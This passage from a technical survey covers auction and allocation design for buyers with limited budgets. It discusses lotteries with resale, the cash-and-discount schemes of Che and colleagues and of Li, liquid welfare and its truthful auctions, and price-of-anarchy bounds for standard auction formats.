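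If people cannot transfer the benefit they get from the good, as with housing they live in, the market and the lottery with resale both lead to Pareto optimal outcomes. Pareto optimality therefore gives the planner no reason to choose the lottery. Comparing total value does give a reason, and so does a weaker comparison that doesn't require adding up people's values. For any value, the share of units held by people who value them above it is at least as high after the lottery with resale as after the market.

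### Combining a discount with cash

A lottery with resale attracts people who only want to sell, and each unit they win leaves one fewer for poor people with high values. Che and colleagues therefore look for the best possible scheme in a simpler model, where value and wealth are each either high or low.

Suppose people value a good at 12 or 4 and have wealth of 12 or 1, with each of the four combinations equally common, and there is enough of the good for half of them. In the first best, everyone with a high value gets a unit, for an average value of 12 per unit. In the market, the rich get every unit, and the average is 8. A free lottery with resale yields 10. The planner could also give everyone enough cash to pay a price of 4, at which only people with high values are eager to buy. But the poor would need 3 each, and giving that amount to everyone would cost 3 per head, while sales would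 raise only 2 per head.

The formulas of Che and colleagues give an optimal scheme with three options:

- Rich people with high values buy the good for 3.2.
- Poor people with high values take an 80 per cent chance of getting it for 1.
- People with low values take 2 in cash and a 10 per cent chance of getting the good for free.

This yields an average value of 11.2, and the planner breaks even. The cash goes to rich and poor people with low values, because its purpose is to keep them out of the discounted lottery rather than to relieve poverty. The lottery would be worth 2.4 to them, the same as the third option. Rich people with high values gain 8.8 whether they buy or enter the lottery. If the planner raised the chance of winning above 80 per cent, she would have to offer people with low values more cash and charge rich people with high values less, and she would run a deficit.

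In practice, instead of offering a menu, she can let people choose between 2.4 in cash and a lottery for the right to buy at 1, and then allow resale with a tax of 8. Everyone with a high value enters the lottery, as do a quarter of those with low values, and each entrant wins with probability 0.8. The resale price is 12, of which a seller keeps only 4, so entering the lottery to resell earns no more on average than taking the cash. Lottery sales and the resale tax together fund the cash payments.

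Outsiders who have no use for the good are harder to deter. When the United States assigned mobile telephone licences by lottery, it received nearly 400,000 applications. Che and colleagues show that if the number of potential speculators is very large and the planner cannot restrict resale, no scheme does appreciably better than the market. Delaying resale can help. In the example, banning resale for the first three quarters of the good's useful life lowers the resale price to 1, the price lottery winners paid. Speculators then stay away, and the average value is 8.5 instead of 8.

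### Checking who is poor

If the planner could see people's wealth, she could achieve the first best in this example. She would offer the good to every poor person at a price of 1 and allow resale. The poor with high values would keep their units, and the other poor people would sell theirs to the rich with high values. Che and colleagues show that even an imperfect sign of low wealth helps, because fewer rich people can then pass for poor. Favouring the poor therefore raises total value even if the planner does not care about redistribution.

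Li (2021), in *Mechanism design with financially constrained agents and costly verification*, assumes the planner can check a person's budget, at a cost, and punish anyone who lied. There are again two possible budgets, but values can lie anywhere in a range. In the best scheme, people who report a low budget receive more cash and pay less to enter the lottery. The planner inspects only these people, at random, and is more likely to inspect those with a better chance of getting the good.

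How the planner should help the poor depends on the cost of inspection. If inspections are cheap, she mainly gives the poor extra cash, which does not distort who gets the good. But every rich person would be tempted to claim to be poor to get extra cash, while only those who value the good highly would be tempted to do so for a discount. The planner therefore shifts from cash to discounts as inspections become more expensive. When they are expensive enough, she stops inspecting and treats both groups alike, as in the scheme of Che and colleagues.

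Li compares the scheme with public housing in Singapore, where the government sells new flats by lottery and checks applicants' incomes. Buyers who receive a housing grant must live in their flat for at least five years before they can resell it, while others face a shorter wait or none. Similarly, people who buy at a deeper discount in Li's scheme pay a higher resale tax. Losers of Li's lottery still pay for their tickets, whereas in Singapore only people who get a flat pay. Li finds that a scheme without payments by losers would have broadly similar features.

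These schemes assume that nobody wants more than one unit. Li reports that Richter (2019) found a simpler scheme to be best when people want unlimited quantities at a constant value per unit, as in the divisible-good model. That scheme sets a single price per unit and gives everyone the same cash payment.

### When the seller can only set prices

Finster, Goldberg and Lock (2025), in *Competitive and revenue-optimal pricing with budgets*, rule out cash payments and lotteries as well. Online advertising auctions, one of their two applications, take a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for elaborate schemes. In the other, exchanges of financial assets, lotteries and cash would attract speculators. Their seller offers several divisible goods and can set only a price per unit for each. An outcome is feasible if every buyer gets what she would choose at those prices, given her budget,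 and the total does not exceed the supply. They call a feasible outcome constrained utilitarian efficient if no other feasible outcome has a higher total value.

In the earlier example of a single good and two buyers with values of 10 and 4, the best price is 2, which produces the equal split. To give the higher-value buyer more, the seller would have to lower the price, but then the other buyer would also want more, and there would not be enough. At a higher price, some of the good would go unsold.

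Finster and colleagues show that the best outcome is always a competitive equilibrium, in which the seller sells everything that has a positive price. Let $p$ be the equilibrium prices and $x_i$ what buyer $i$ gets at them, and let $y_i$ be what she gets in some other feasible outcome. If she could afford $y_i$ at the equilibrium prices, she must like $x_i$ at least as much:

$$v_i(x_i) - p \cdot x_i \ \ge\ v_i(y_i) - p \cdot y_i.$$

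Adding this up over all buyers shows that total value is higher in equilibrium than in the other outcome, by at least the equilibrium price of whatever the other outcome leaves unsold. So the other outcome can match that total only if it also sells everything.

The affordability step is sound when values are linear, because Finster and colleagues prove that equilibrium prices are then the lowest feasible ones. They state the result for all concave values, but it can fail when goods are complements. Suppose a seller has one unit each of goods A and B, and two buyers each have a budget of 1. Buyer 1 wants only A and values it at 10 per unit, while buyer 2 wants A and B in equal amounts and values each pair at 5. In equilibrium, A costs 2 and B is free, each buyer gets half of A, and total value is 7.5. If the seller charges 1.5 for each good instead, buyer 2 can afford only a third of a unit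 of each, buyer 1 gets two thirds of A, and total value rises to about 8.3, although two thirds of B is unsold.

With linear values, the market-clearing prices also maximise the seller's revenue. In the example with one good, she collects both budgets in full, so no other price could earn more. The seller therefore does not have to choose between revenue and welfare, though higher prices sometimes earn just as much while selling less.

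Finster and colleagues find that the market maximises welfare, while Che and colleagues find that a lottery with resale beats it. The two results are compatible because Che's planner has tools that a seller who can only set prices does not. A second best depends on the tools available, so a claim that an auction is constrained efficient means little without a list of them. Finster and colleagues also assume that buyers do not act strategically, so their result does not cover cases where a large buyer understates her demand to lower the price, as in Roughgarden's example with two units.

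### What the auctioneer needs to know

The auctioneer doesn't always need to know the distribution of values, although designs of this kind are often criticised for depending on it. Maskin's threshold of 1/2, for instance, is right only for one distribution and one budget, but the auctioneer doesn't have to calculate it. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, points out that the all-pay auction has the same rules for every distribution, and that the bidders create the right pool themselves when they choose their bids. If budgets are equal and public, and values are independent draws from a single distribution in which higher values are not more likely than lower ones, the all-pay auction achieves the full second best. The bidders still need to know the distribution, or at least bid as if they did.

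In *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*, Feng and Hartline (2018) prove that no single truthful auction can achieve the second best for every such distribution. Their example has two bidders with budgets of 1 and values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5.5. The best truthful auction is a version of the clinching auction that also pools a middle range of values, and it achieves at most 99 per cent of the second-best welfare. This version has higher expected welfare than the ordinary clinching auction, which is the only truthful and Pareto-optimal auction that treats two such bidders alike. So maximising expected welfare can mean giving up Pareto optimality, even among truthful auctions.

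Under the same conditions, the ordinary clinching auction achieves at least $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of the second best. If higher values can be more likely than lower ones, the guarantees fall by half, to 50 per cent for the all-pay auction and about 18 per cent for the clinching auction. *Prior-free Auctions for Budgeted Agents* (2012) compares the clinching auction with envy-free outcomes, in which no bidder would prefer to get what another bidder gets and pay what that bidder pays. When all budgets are equal, the clinching auction achieves at least half the total value of the best envy-free outcome.

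All these percentages are relative to a benchmark that may be low. If two bidders have no money and their values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the second best is a free lottery, which has an expected welfare of 1/2, compared with 2/3 for the first best. The gap would be wider if the values were more spread out.

The symmetry assumption is a more serious limitation. Maskin shows that the all-pay auction can fail even without budget limits if one buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 10. The two buyers' highest bids must be equal, since otherwise the buyer with the higher one could lower it and still be sure of winning. A buyer with a value slightly below 10 therefore bids less than a rival with a value of 1, and can lose to her.

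With three or more buyers, Maskin solves this by asking each buyer to report her own value and the probabilities she assigns to the others' values. The auctioneer uses the other buyers' reports about buyer 1 and each other to set buyer 1's payment and chance of winning. To make these reports honest, the auctioneer pays each buyer a small amount according to a scoring rule. If a buyer reports that a rival's value is $x$ with probability $\hat q(x)$, she receives $k \log \hat q(x)$ plus a constant when the rival reports $x$. Her expected reward is highest if she states the true probabilities. The constants can make these payments positive and as small as the auctioneer likes, so they barely breach the ban on paying bidders.

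Feng and Hartline regard mechanisms that rely on bidders' reports about one another as "fragile and impractical", because such mechanisms rest on too literal a reading of equilibrium theory. The lottery with resale is much less demanding. The planner can give the good away without knowing any distribution, and people only have to decide whether to keep a unit, sell it or buy one at the going price. The lottery produces more total value than the market. The best mix of discounts, cash and resale taxes would produce still more, but that mix depends on the distribution.

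## The case for counting value only up to the budget

Maskin and his successors keep total value as the goal and look for the auction that loses least of it. Dobzinski and Paes Leme instead change what the auctioneer adds up. They count each bidder's value only up to her budget and call the total liquid welfare:

$$\bar W(x) = \sum_i \min(v_i x_i,\ b_i).$$

In the earlier example, bidders A and B value the good at 10 and 4, and each has a budget of 1. If A gets the whole good, liquid welfare is 1, because her value of 10 counts only up to her budget. An equal split gives 2, which is the maximum because the budgets add up to 2. Any split that gives A at least a tenth of the good and B at least a quarter also reaches this maximum, although social welfare across these splits ranges from 4.6 to 8.5.

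### What an all-knowing seller could collect

Dobzinski and Paes Leme start from the fact that, without budgets, the social welfare of an allocation is the most revenue that a seller who knew every value could extract from it. The seller could charge each bidder just under what her share is worth to her. With budgets, the seller can collect no more from each bidder than the smaller of her value and her budget, so the most revenue the seller can extract is the liquid welfare. The two measures are equal when every bidder's budget is at least as large as the value she receives.

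They also justify this approach without mentioning revenue. In their view, an auctioneer should measure efficiency against the money bidders have at the time of the auction, and need not speculate about what bidders might later earn from the goods they win.

They are also motivated by dissatisfaction with Pareto optimality. They see the uniqueness theorem, which others took as support for the clinching auction, as bad news because it leaves a designer who also cares about revenue or fairness with only one option. They therefore want a measure that assigns a number to every outcome and that more than one kind of truthful auction can at least approximate.

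They intend liquid welfare for markets like internet advertising, where the designer wants a mix of efficiency and revenue and has reason to favour participants who bring money. They rule it out for other settings, such as allocating hospital beds.

### Earlier uses of the cap

Dobzinski and Paes Leme trace the measure to Chawla and colleagues, who bounded an auction's revenue using each bidder's "extractable value", the smaller of her value and her budget. When budgets are public and each bidder is either served or not, an auctioneer can cap each bidder's value at her budget, run the best auction for the capped values, and still earn at least half of the maximum revenue.

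Chawla and colleagues, however, reject the cap for welfare. Their example with two different items showed that an auctioneer can secure most of the maximum social welfare even if bidders have no money. Liquid welfare does not capture this, because it is zero for every allocation when all budgets are zero.

Syrgkanis and Tardos independently introduced liquid welfare under the name "effective welfare". They use it only as a benchmark, proving that the social welfare of an equilibrium is at least some fraction of the highest possible effective welfare. Dobzinski and Paes Leme prove the stronger result that the liquid welfare of their truthful auctions is at least some fraction of its maximum. Since an allocation's social welfare is never below its liquid welfare, social welfare is also at least that fraction of the maximum liquid welfare.

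Later authors have applied the measure well beyond simple auctions. *Simple combinatorial auctions with budget constraints* (2020) lists applications to lottery pricing, to online auctions and to advance deals for advertising space.

### Exact for one item but not for a divisible good

With a single indivisible item, the auctioneer can maximise liquid welfare exactly. A bidder contributes $\min(v_i, b_i)$ if she wins and nothing if she loses, so the item should go to the bidder with the highest capped value. A second-price auction on the capped values does that, and it is truthful when budgets are public. VCG on the capped values does the same whenever each bidder is either served or not.

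If budgets are private, a tie can give a bidder a reason to misreport her budget. Lu and Xiao, in *Improved Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, consider two bidders who each value the item at 2 and have a budget of 1. If both are honest, at least one wins with a probability below 1. That bidder could claim a budget of 1.5, win for certain and still pay only 1. The earlier claim that this auction elicits private budgets therefore holds only if the two highest capped values differ.

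When the good is divisible, each unit given to bidder $i$ adds $v_i$ to liquid welfare until she reaches her cap $b_i$, and nothing after that. The auctioneer therefore maximises liquid welfare by serving bidders in decreasing order of $v_i$, giving each one $b_i/v_i$, which is just enough to reach her cap, until the good runs out.

This rule gives a bidder less once her value is high enough, because she then needs less of the good to reach her cap. Dobzinski and Paes Leme illustrate the problem with a bidder who has a budget of 1 and faces two rivals, one with a value of 2 and a budget of 1, and the other with a value of 1 and a budget of 1/4.

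| The bidder's value | Her share in the optimal allocation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

At a value of 1.5, she is second in line and gets the half that the first rival leaves. At 2.5, she is first but needs only 0.4.

No payments can make her report these values honestly. Let $p$ be her payment when she reports 1.5 and $p'$ her payment when she reports 2.5. With a true value of 1.5, she must not gain by reporting 2.5, and with a true value of 2.5 she must not gain by reporting 1.5:

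$$1.5 \times 0.5 - p \ \ge\ 1.5 \times 0.4 - p', \qquad 2.5 \times 0.4 - p' \ \ge\ 2.5 \times 0.5 - p.$$

The first inequality requires $p - p' \le 0.15$ and the second requires $p - p' \ge 0.25$. More generally, in a truthful auction a bidder's share never falls as her value rises.

Capping each bidder's value for the whole good avoids this problem but can lose most of the achievable liquid welfare. Suppose one bidder has a value and a budget of 2, and 100 others each have a value of 1,000 and a budget of 1. A second-price auction on the capped values would give everything to the first bidder, for a liquid welfare of 2. The auctioneer could instead split a tenth of the good equally among the others, enough for each one's value to reach their budget, and give the first bidder the rest, for a liquid welfare of almost 102.

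### Two auctions within a factor of two

The clinching auction always achieves at least half of the maximum liquid welfare. When bidders' budgets are public, an auctioneer can therefore have both this guarantee and Pareto optimality.

If the highest-value bidder's budget is at least the second-highest value, she gets the whole good. The maximum liquid welfare is then at most her contribution plus the second-highest value, which is no more than twice the liquid welfare the auction achieves.

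In the other case, Dobzinski and Paes Leme compare the maximum with the auction's revenue, which can never exceed its liquid welfare because no honest bidder pays more than her value or her budget. Let $p_0$ be the price at which clinching starts and $p_f$ the price at which it ends. In any allocation, bidders with values above $p_0$ contribute at most their budgets, and everyone else contributes at most $p_0$ per unit. The auctioneer's revenue is large for two separate reasons:

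- Bidders with values above $p_f$ spend their whole budgets.
- A bidder who leaves between $p_0$ and $p_f$ buys nothing, but when she leaves she frees the amount $b_i/v_i$ that she could have afforded. At least one rival clinches that much at a price of $v_i$, and so pays at least $b_i$. The auctioneer sells the rest of the good for at least $p_0$ per unit.

Each of these gives a lower bound on revenue. If the budget of the bidder whose value equals $p_f$ is divided between the two bounds, their sum is at least the maximum liquid welfare. Twice the revenue is therefore also at least the maximum liquid welfare.

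Dobzinski and Paes Leme construct a uniform-price auction to show that liquid welfare allows other designs. The auctioneer uses everyone's reported value and known budget to compute the price at which demand equals supply, and gives each bidder what she would buy at that price. Charging that price would tempt bidders to understate their values, as in Roughgarden's example. The auctioneer therefore sets payments by the formula that truthfulness required for Maskin's buyers, with each bidder's share in place of her chance of winning. These payments never exceed the bidders' budgets.

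Suppose two bidders have values of 3 and 2 and budgets of 1 each. In the uniform-price auction, the market-clearing price is 2 and each bidder gets half the good, so liquid welfare is 2, the maximum. In the clinching auction, the low bidder gets only 3/8 of the good, worth 0.75 to her, and liquid welfare is 1.75. Dobzinski and Paes Leme prove that liquid welfare is never lower in the uniform-price auction than in the clinching auction, whatever the values and budgets.

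But the uniform-price auction is not Pareto optimal. In this example each bidder pays $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which leaves the high bidder with 0.31 to spend. Both would gain if she bought some of the low bidder's share at a price between 2 and 3 per unit. By the uniqueness theorem, any truthful auction that departs from the clinching outcome must sometimes fail in this way. A designer who ranks auctions by liquid welfare would still prefer the uniform-price auction.

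### Between 4/3 and 1.618

No truthful auction can guarantee a ratio below 4/3, even with two bidders and public budgets. Suppose both have a budget of 1 and a value of 100. One of them, say bidder 1, gets at most half of the good. If her value were 1 instead, a truthful auction could not give her more, so she would contribute at most 0.5 to liquid welfare. Bidder 2 can contribute at most 1, so the total would be at most 1.5. But bidder 2 needs only 1 per cent of the good to reach her cap, and if bidder 1 got the rest, liquid welfare would be 1.99. The ratio of 1.99 to 1.5 is just under 4/3, and it approaches 4/3 if we replace 100 with larger and larger values.

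This limit is exact for two bidders with equal public budgets, because Dobzinski and Paes Leme give an auction that achieves it. When both budgets are 1, the high bidder gets the whole good if the lower value $v$ is at most 1/3, and the bidders split it equally if $v$ is at least 1. For $v$ between 1/3 and 1, the low bidder gets a share of $\frac34 - \frac{1}{4v}$.

For more bidders or unequal budgets, Dobzinski and Paes Leme's best ratio is 2. Both their general auctions do badly when a bidder with a high value and a small budget can buy the whole good cheaply. Lu and Xiao reduce the ratio to the golden ratio, $\varphi = (1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$, for public budgets and linear values. In their auction, a bidder can spend only part of her budget at the lowest price and must pay more per unit to spend the rest. Her budget therefore buys a smaller share, which leaves some of the good for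 bidders with lower values.

Suppose bidder A has a value of 100 and a budget of 1, while bidder B has a value of 1 and unlimited money. Lu and Xiao's formulas then give the third row of this table.

| Allocation | A's share | B's share | Liquid welfare | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest liquid welfare | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Clinching or uniform-price auction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
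| Lu and Xiao's auction | 0.618 | 0.236 | 1.236 | About 62 |

Their auction leaves almost 15 per cent of the good unsold, so it is not Pareto optimal. It also achieves lower social welfare than the other two auctions, and the allocation with the highest liquid welfare achieves only about 2 per cent of the maximum social welfare. Liquid welfare is therefore not simply an achievable substitute for social welfare, because an auctioneer who comes closer to maximising one can move further from maximising the other.

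The best possible ratio for public budgets lies between 4/3 and 1.618. This gap seems to have remained open for at least a decade, because *Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities on Budgets* still cited Lu and Xiao's result in April 2025 as the improvement on a ratio of 2. That paper studies bidders whose budgets grow with the amount their rivals receive. It gives a truthful auction with a ratio of 3 and proves that no truthful auction can have a ratio below 2.

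### Private budgets and diminishing values

Liquid welfare has its clearest advantage where Pareto optimality cannot be achieved. Dobzinski and Paes Leme construct a deterministic auction of a divisible good that is truthful even when budgets are private and bidders value each additional amount of the good less. Either condition alone rules out an auction that is truthful, deterministic and Pareto optimal.

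The auctioneer first finds the pivot, the bidder with the highest capped value for half of the good. The auctioneer then divides one half into slices, whose number grows with the logarithm of the number of bidders. The price per unit starts at a quarter of the pivot's capped value and doubles with each slice, and the other bidders take turns buying what they want. The pivot can either buy the other half for twice the second-highest capped value or buy what she could have bought in a similar sale with prices based on the runner-up's capped value. No bidder can improve the prices she faces by lying.

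The auctioneer doesn't know the right price, so she tries a wide range of prices, and only a few of the slices may have a suitable price. The ratio is therefore of order $\log n$ for $n$ bidders with diminishing values. It rises to order $\log^2 n$ for the broader class of subadditive values, where two amounts together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

Lu and Xiao replace these growing ratios with a constant, 34, for private budgets and any values at all. Their auctioneer randomly picks one of three procedures:

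- With probability 5/21, she offers the whole good to the bidder with the highest capped value, at about 5 per cent more than the second-highest. If that bidder is unwilling or unable to pay, nobody gets it.
- With probability 10/21, she splits the bidders into two random groups and finds the highest capped value in one. She offers the whole good to members of the other group in turn, at about 5 per cent less than that value.
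- With probability 2/7, she again splits the bidders at random and sells half of the good to each group. The price per unit is 0.3 times the maximum liquid welfare that the other group could produce from the whole good.

If one bidder could contribute a large part of the maximum liquid welfare, one of the first two procedures does well. If the maximum depends on many bidders, both random groups are likely to resemble the whole population, so each can be used to set a useful price for the other. The auction is truthful for every random draw, which is a stronger property than that of the payment lottery of Bhattacharya and colleagues.

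A ratio of 34 guarantees only about 3 per cent of the maximum. With $n$ bidders, giving the whole good to a random bidder for free has a ratio of at most $n$, so this lottery has the better guarantee when there are fewer than 34 bidders. *Truthful Secretaries with Budgets* (2015) makes the same observation about small numbers of bidders, in a setting where they arrive one at a time in random order. Its auction has a ratio of 2,443. These results show that the ratio need not grow with the number of bidders, but they give little reason to use these auctions in practice. The lower limit of 4/3 also applies when budgets are private, which leaves a very wide gap between 4/3 and 34.

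### Different items

Fotakis, Lotidis and Podimata (2018), in *A Bridge between Liquid and Social Welfare in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, adapt auctions that others designed for bidders without budgets. There are $m$ different indivisible items, and the bidders' values are submodular, meaning that an extra item adds less value the more items a bidder already has. The auctioneer posts a price for each item, and each bidder in turn chooses the bundle they like best. If each price is half of what the item contributes to the optimal allocation, the result is within a constant factor of the maximum.

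With budgets, a bidder chooses the bundle $S$ with the largest surplus of value over price among those she can afford. Write $\bar v(S)$ for the smaller of her value for $S$ and her budget, and $p(S)$ for its price. For any other available bundle $T$,

$$\bar v(S) \ \ge\ \bar v(T) - p(T).$$

If $T$ costs more than her budget, the right-hand side is negative. If she can afford $T$, either her value for $S$ already reaches her cap, or it is at least the surplus she could get from $T$. Her own choice therefore never does much worse for liquid welfare than a cheap alternative, which is enough for the existing proofs to carry over.

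The auctioneer must still find good prices without knowing the bidders' values. In the worst case, Fotakis and colleagues achieve a ratio of order $\log m$. They also state, without details, that the method yields order $\sqrt{\log m}$. The ratio is constant if the auctioneer knows the distribution of values, or if the market is so competitive that removing a random half of the bidders barely reduces the maximum liquid welfare. In such a competitive market, she can use one half of the bidders to set prices for the other half.

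### Does the cap misdescribe what bidders want?

Before Dobzinski and Paes Leme proposed liquid welfare, Dobzinski and colleagues dismissed the idea of capping values at the budget. In the slides for their talk on the clinching auction, they mentioned earlier work that replaces a bidder's value for a set of items with the smaller of that value and her budget, and then treats her as an ordinary quasi-linear bidder. They objected that this "doesn't really capture the issue", and gave marginal utilities as an example.

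Capping values at the budget can misrepresent what a bidder wants. If a bidder has a value of 10 and a budget of 1, the capped model implies that she stops wanting more of the good once she has a tenth of it. In fact, she would take the rest as long as she paid no more than 1 in total. The model can also mispredict choices between items. Fotakis and colleagues describe a bidder with a budget of 2 who values item $a$ at 10 and item $b$ at 2, when $a$ costs 2 and $b$ costs 1. She wants $a$, for a gain of 8. With capped values, both items are worth 2 to her, so the model predicts that she will choose $b$.

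The objection does not apply to the definition of liquid welfare, because the cap is in the auctioneer's objective, not the bidder's utility. Dobzinski and Paes Leme assume the same utility as the slides do, and they require honesty to be optimal for bidders with that utility. Fotakis and colleagues also let each bidder choose according to her true values and budget, and apply the cap only when they evaluate the result.

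The objection does apply to an auction that treats capped values as if they were the bidders' real preferences. A variation on the example of Fotakis and colleagues contradicts Dobzinski and Paes Leme's claim that VCG on capped values is truthful and maximises liquid welfare when $n$ bidders each receive one of $n$ different items. Let bidder 1 have the same values and budget as before, and let bidder 2 value $a$ at 1 and $b$ at nothing. Liquid welfare is highest, at 3, if bidder 1 gets $b$ and bidder 2 gets $a$. But if bidder 1 claims that $b$ is worthless to her, an auction that maximises liquid welfare on the reported values will give her $a$. She then gains at least 8, because she pays at most her budget of 2, whereas she gains at most 2 if she is honest. So when the items differ, no truthful auction that never pays bidders can always maximise liquid welfare, even if each bidder receives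 only one item and the auctioneer knows every budget.

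## How simple auctions perform on liquid welfare

Large markets rarely use truthful auctions. Kroll and colleagues explain that sellers of bonds, carbon allowances and advertising usually choose simple formats because their markets are so large. In these formats, bidders submit little more than one bid per item, unit or click. Google's Ad Exchange, for example, adopted first-price auctions in September 2019 (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, 2025). Winners in a first-price auction pay what they bid, so a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even if she wins.

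Researchers evaluate such auctions by studying their equilibria, in which no bidder can gain by changing only her own bids. The price of anarchy is the best possible value of an objective divided by its value in the worst equilibrium. If it is 2, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value.

Suppose bidder A values an item at 1,000 and has a budget of 1, while bidder B values it at 2 and has a budget of 2. In a first-price auction where B wins ties, both bid 1 and B gets the item. Social welfare is 2 out of a possible 1,000, and the ratio of possible to achieved welfare grows without limit as A's value rises. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, gives this kind of failure as the reason researchers measure liquid welfare instead. B contributes 2 to liquid welfare, which is more than the 1 that A would contribute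 by winning.

The outcome is also Pareto optimal, because A can offer B only 1 for the item. But Pareto optimality is a yes-or-no criterion. A researcher can check whether every equilibrium of an auction meets it but cannot use it to measure how far an equilibrium falls short, so it does not give a price of anarchy.

### Two guarantees that are easy to confuse

Whereas Syrgkanis and Tardos compare the social welfare of an equilibrium with the highest possible liquid welfare, Azar, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Liquid Price of Anarchy*, compare its liquid welfare with that same maximum. If $\text{OPT}$ is the highest possible liquid welfare and $\alpha$ is the ratio, the two guarantees are

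$$\text{social welfare} \ge \frac{\text{OPT}}{\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{liquid welfare} \ge \frac{\text{OPT}}{\alpha}.$$

A guarantee on liquid welfare implies the same guarantee on social welfare, but not the other way round. Suppose ten bidders each value a divisible good at 10 and have a budget of 1. Liquid welfare is highest, at 10, if each gets a tenth of the good. If one bidder gets everything, liquid welfare is only 1, but social welfare is still 10, so the allocation looks perfect by the measure of Syrgkanis and Tardos.

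Azar and colleagues report that the results of Syrgkanis and Tardos imply a ratio of about 1.58 for simultaneous first-price auctions and 2 for all-pay auctions. For liquid welfare at equilibrium, Azar and colleagues prove a ratio of 2 in simultaneous first-price auctions if bidders do not randomise. If bidders do randomise, the ratio is at most 51.5, provided that each item is divided into at least as many equal shares as there are bidders.

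The usual proofs do not work for liquid welfare because they need an objective at least as large as the bidders' total utility. A bidder with a budget of 1 who values an item at 1,000 and buys it for 1 has a utility of 999 but contributes only 1 to liquid welfare.

### Capping value before or after a lottery

When an outcome is random, the auctioneer can apply the cap to each bidder's average value or to the value she actually receives. These give the ex-ante and ex-post versions of liquid welfare:

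$$\sum_i \min\big(\mathbb{E}[v_i(x_i)],\, b_i\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\min(v_i(x_i),\, b_i)\big].$$

Suppose a fair lottery decides which of the ten bidders gets an indivisible item. Each bidder's expected value is 1, which is within her budget, so ex-ante liquid welfare is 10. But after the draw the winner contributes only 1, so ex-post liquid welfare is 1.

The two versions correspond to different ways of collecting money. A seller who knew every value could charge each bidder 1 for a lottery ticket and collect 10 without exceeding anyone's budget. If losers pay nothing, she can collect only 1. The ex-ante version therefore suits auctions in which losers may pay, such as Maskin's.

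The choice between ex-post and ex-ante liquid welfare can decide whether an auction seems to perform well. Azar and colleagues use the ex-post version and find that, with indivisible items and randomised bids, the ratio for first-price auctions can grow in proportion to the number of bidders. Kroll and colleagues use the ex-ante version and find that the ratio is a small constant. However, they also limit only a bidder's average payment, so the measure is not the only difference between the two results.

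This looser budget rule can change which bids form an equilibrium. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, two bidders in a first-price auction have values of 10 and 1 and a budget of 1 each, and the low-value bidder wins ties. If neither can ever pay more than 1, it is an equilibrium for both to bid 1. If the budget limits only the average payment, the high-value bidder can bid 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, which on average costs her 1 and gains her 4. An average budget is a reasonable model for an advertiser in thousands of small auctions a day, but less so for a company bidding for a single spectrum licence.

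### How to bound the loss

Kroll and colleagues study coarse correlated equilibria, in which bids can be random and correlated with one another, and no bidder could do better on average by committing in advance to another way of bidding within her budget. These equilibria matter because the learning algorithms in bidding software can produce them. Many such algorithms ensure that, over a long series of auctions, a bidder does about as well as she would have with the best fixed bid in hindsight. If every bidder uses one of these algorithms, the overall pattern of bids approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

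The proofs compare a bidder's equilibrium utility with what she could gain by bidding for what she would get in the best allocation. In an all-pay auction for one item, a bidder who values it at $v$ could draw her bid at random from the distribution of her rivals' highest bid, adding a tiny amount to win ties. She would win at least half the time and pay about $R$, the average of her rivals' highest bid. Her utility would then be at least about $v/2 - R$, so her equilibrium utility must be at least that high.

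With a budget, she may be unable to afford this change. If her value is 10 and her budget is 1, for example, her new bids might cost 4 on average, and the equilibrium condition covers only changes she can afford. Kroll and colleagues solve this by having her make the change with probability 1/10 and otherwise stay out of the auction. The new bids cost at most 10 on average, so her expected payment is now at most 1. Her utility is at least $\frac{1}{10}(10/2 - R)$, which is no less than $1/2 - R$. This is the original guarantee with her value of 10 replaced by 1, the most she can contribute to liquid welfare.

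For other auctions, the guarantee has the form $\lambda V_i - \mu C_i$. Here $V_i$ is bidder $i$'s contribution to liquid welfare in the best allocation, $C_i$ measures the rival bids she would have to beat, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ depend on the format. Let $L_i$ be her contribution in equilibrium and $P_i$ her average payment. When bidders pay what they bid, the following constraints hold:

- If her equilibrium value reaches her budget, she contributes at least as much as in the best allocation, so $L_i \ge V_i$.
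- Otherwise, her value is her utility plus her payment, so $L_i \ge \lambda V_i - \mu C_i + P_i$.
- She never pays more than she contributes, so $P_i \le L_i$.
- The rival bids to beat add up to no more than revenue, so $\sum_i C_i \le \sum_i P_i$.

Finding the smallest total $\sum_i L_i$ that satisfies these constraints is a linear program, i.e. a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its solution gives

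$$\frac{\text{OPT}}{\sum_i L_i} \le \max\left\{\frac{1}{\lambda},\ \frac{\mu}{\lambda} + 1\right\}.$$

In the all-pay auction, $\lambda$ is essentially 1/2 and $\mu$ is 1, so the ratio is at most 3. Without budgets, it is at most 2. The extra 1 comes from bidders who have reached their budgets, because the argument about changing bids no longer bounds their payments, which can keep others from winning.

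### The bounds for each format

Kroll and colleagues apply this method to most standard auction formats. All the ratios in the table are tight, meaning that some equilibria come arbitrarily close to them.

| Auction | What bidders pay | Ratio without budgets | Ratio with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, several items | Winners pay their bids | 1.582 | 2.188 |
| Discriminatory, identical units | Winners pay their bids | 1.582 | 2.188 |
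| Generalised first-price, advertising slots | Winners pay their bids per click | 1.582 | 2.188 |
| All-pay, several items | Everyone pays her bids | 2 | 3 |
| Second-price, several items* | Winners pay the highest rival bid | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform-price, identical units* | Winners pay the highest losing bid per unit | 2.188 | 2.188 |
| Generalised second-price, advertising slots* | Winners pay the next bid per click | 2.310 | 2.582 |

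*Assumes no overbidding.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues had already established the bound for first-price auctions of several items, for a broad class of values in which items do not complement each other. For the still broader class of subadditive values, the exact ratio is unknown but lies between 2.188 and 3.

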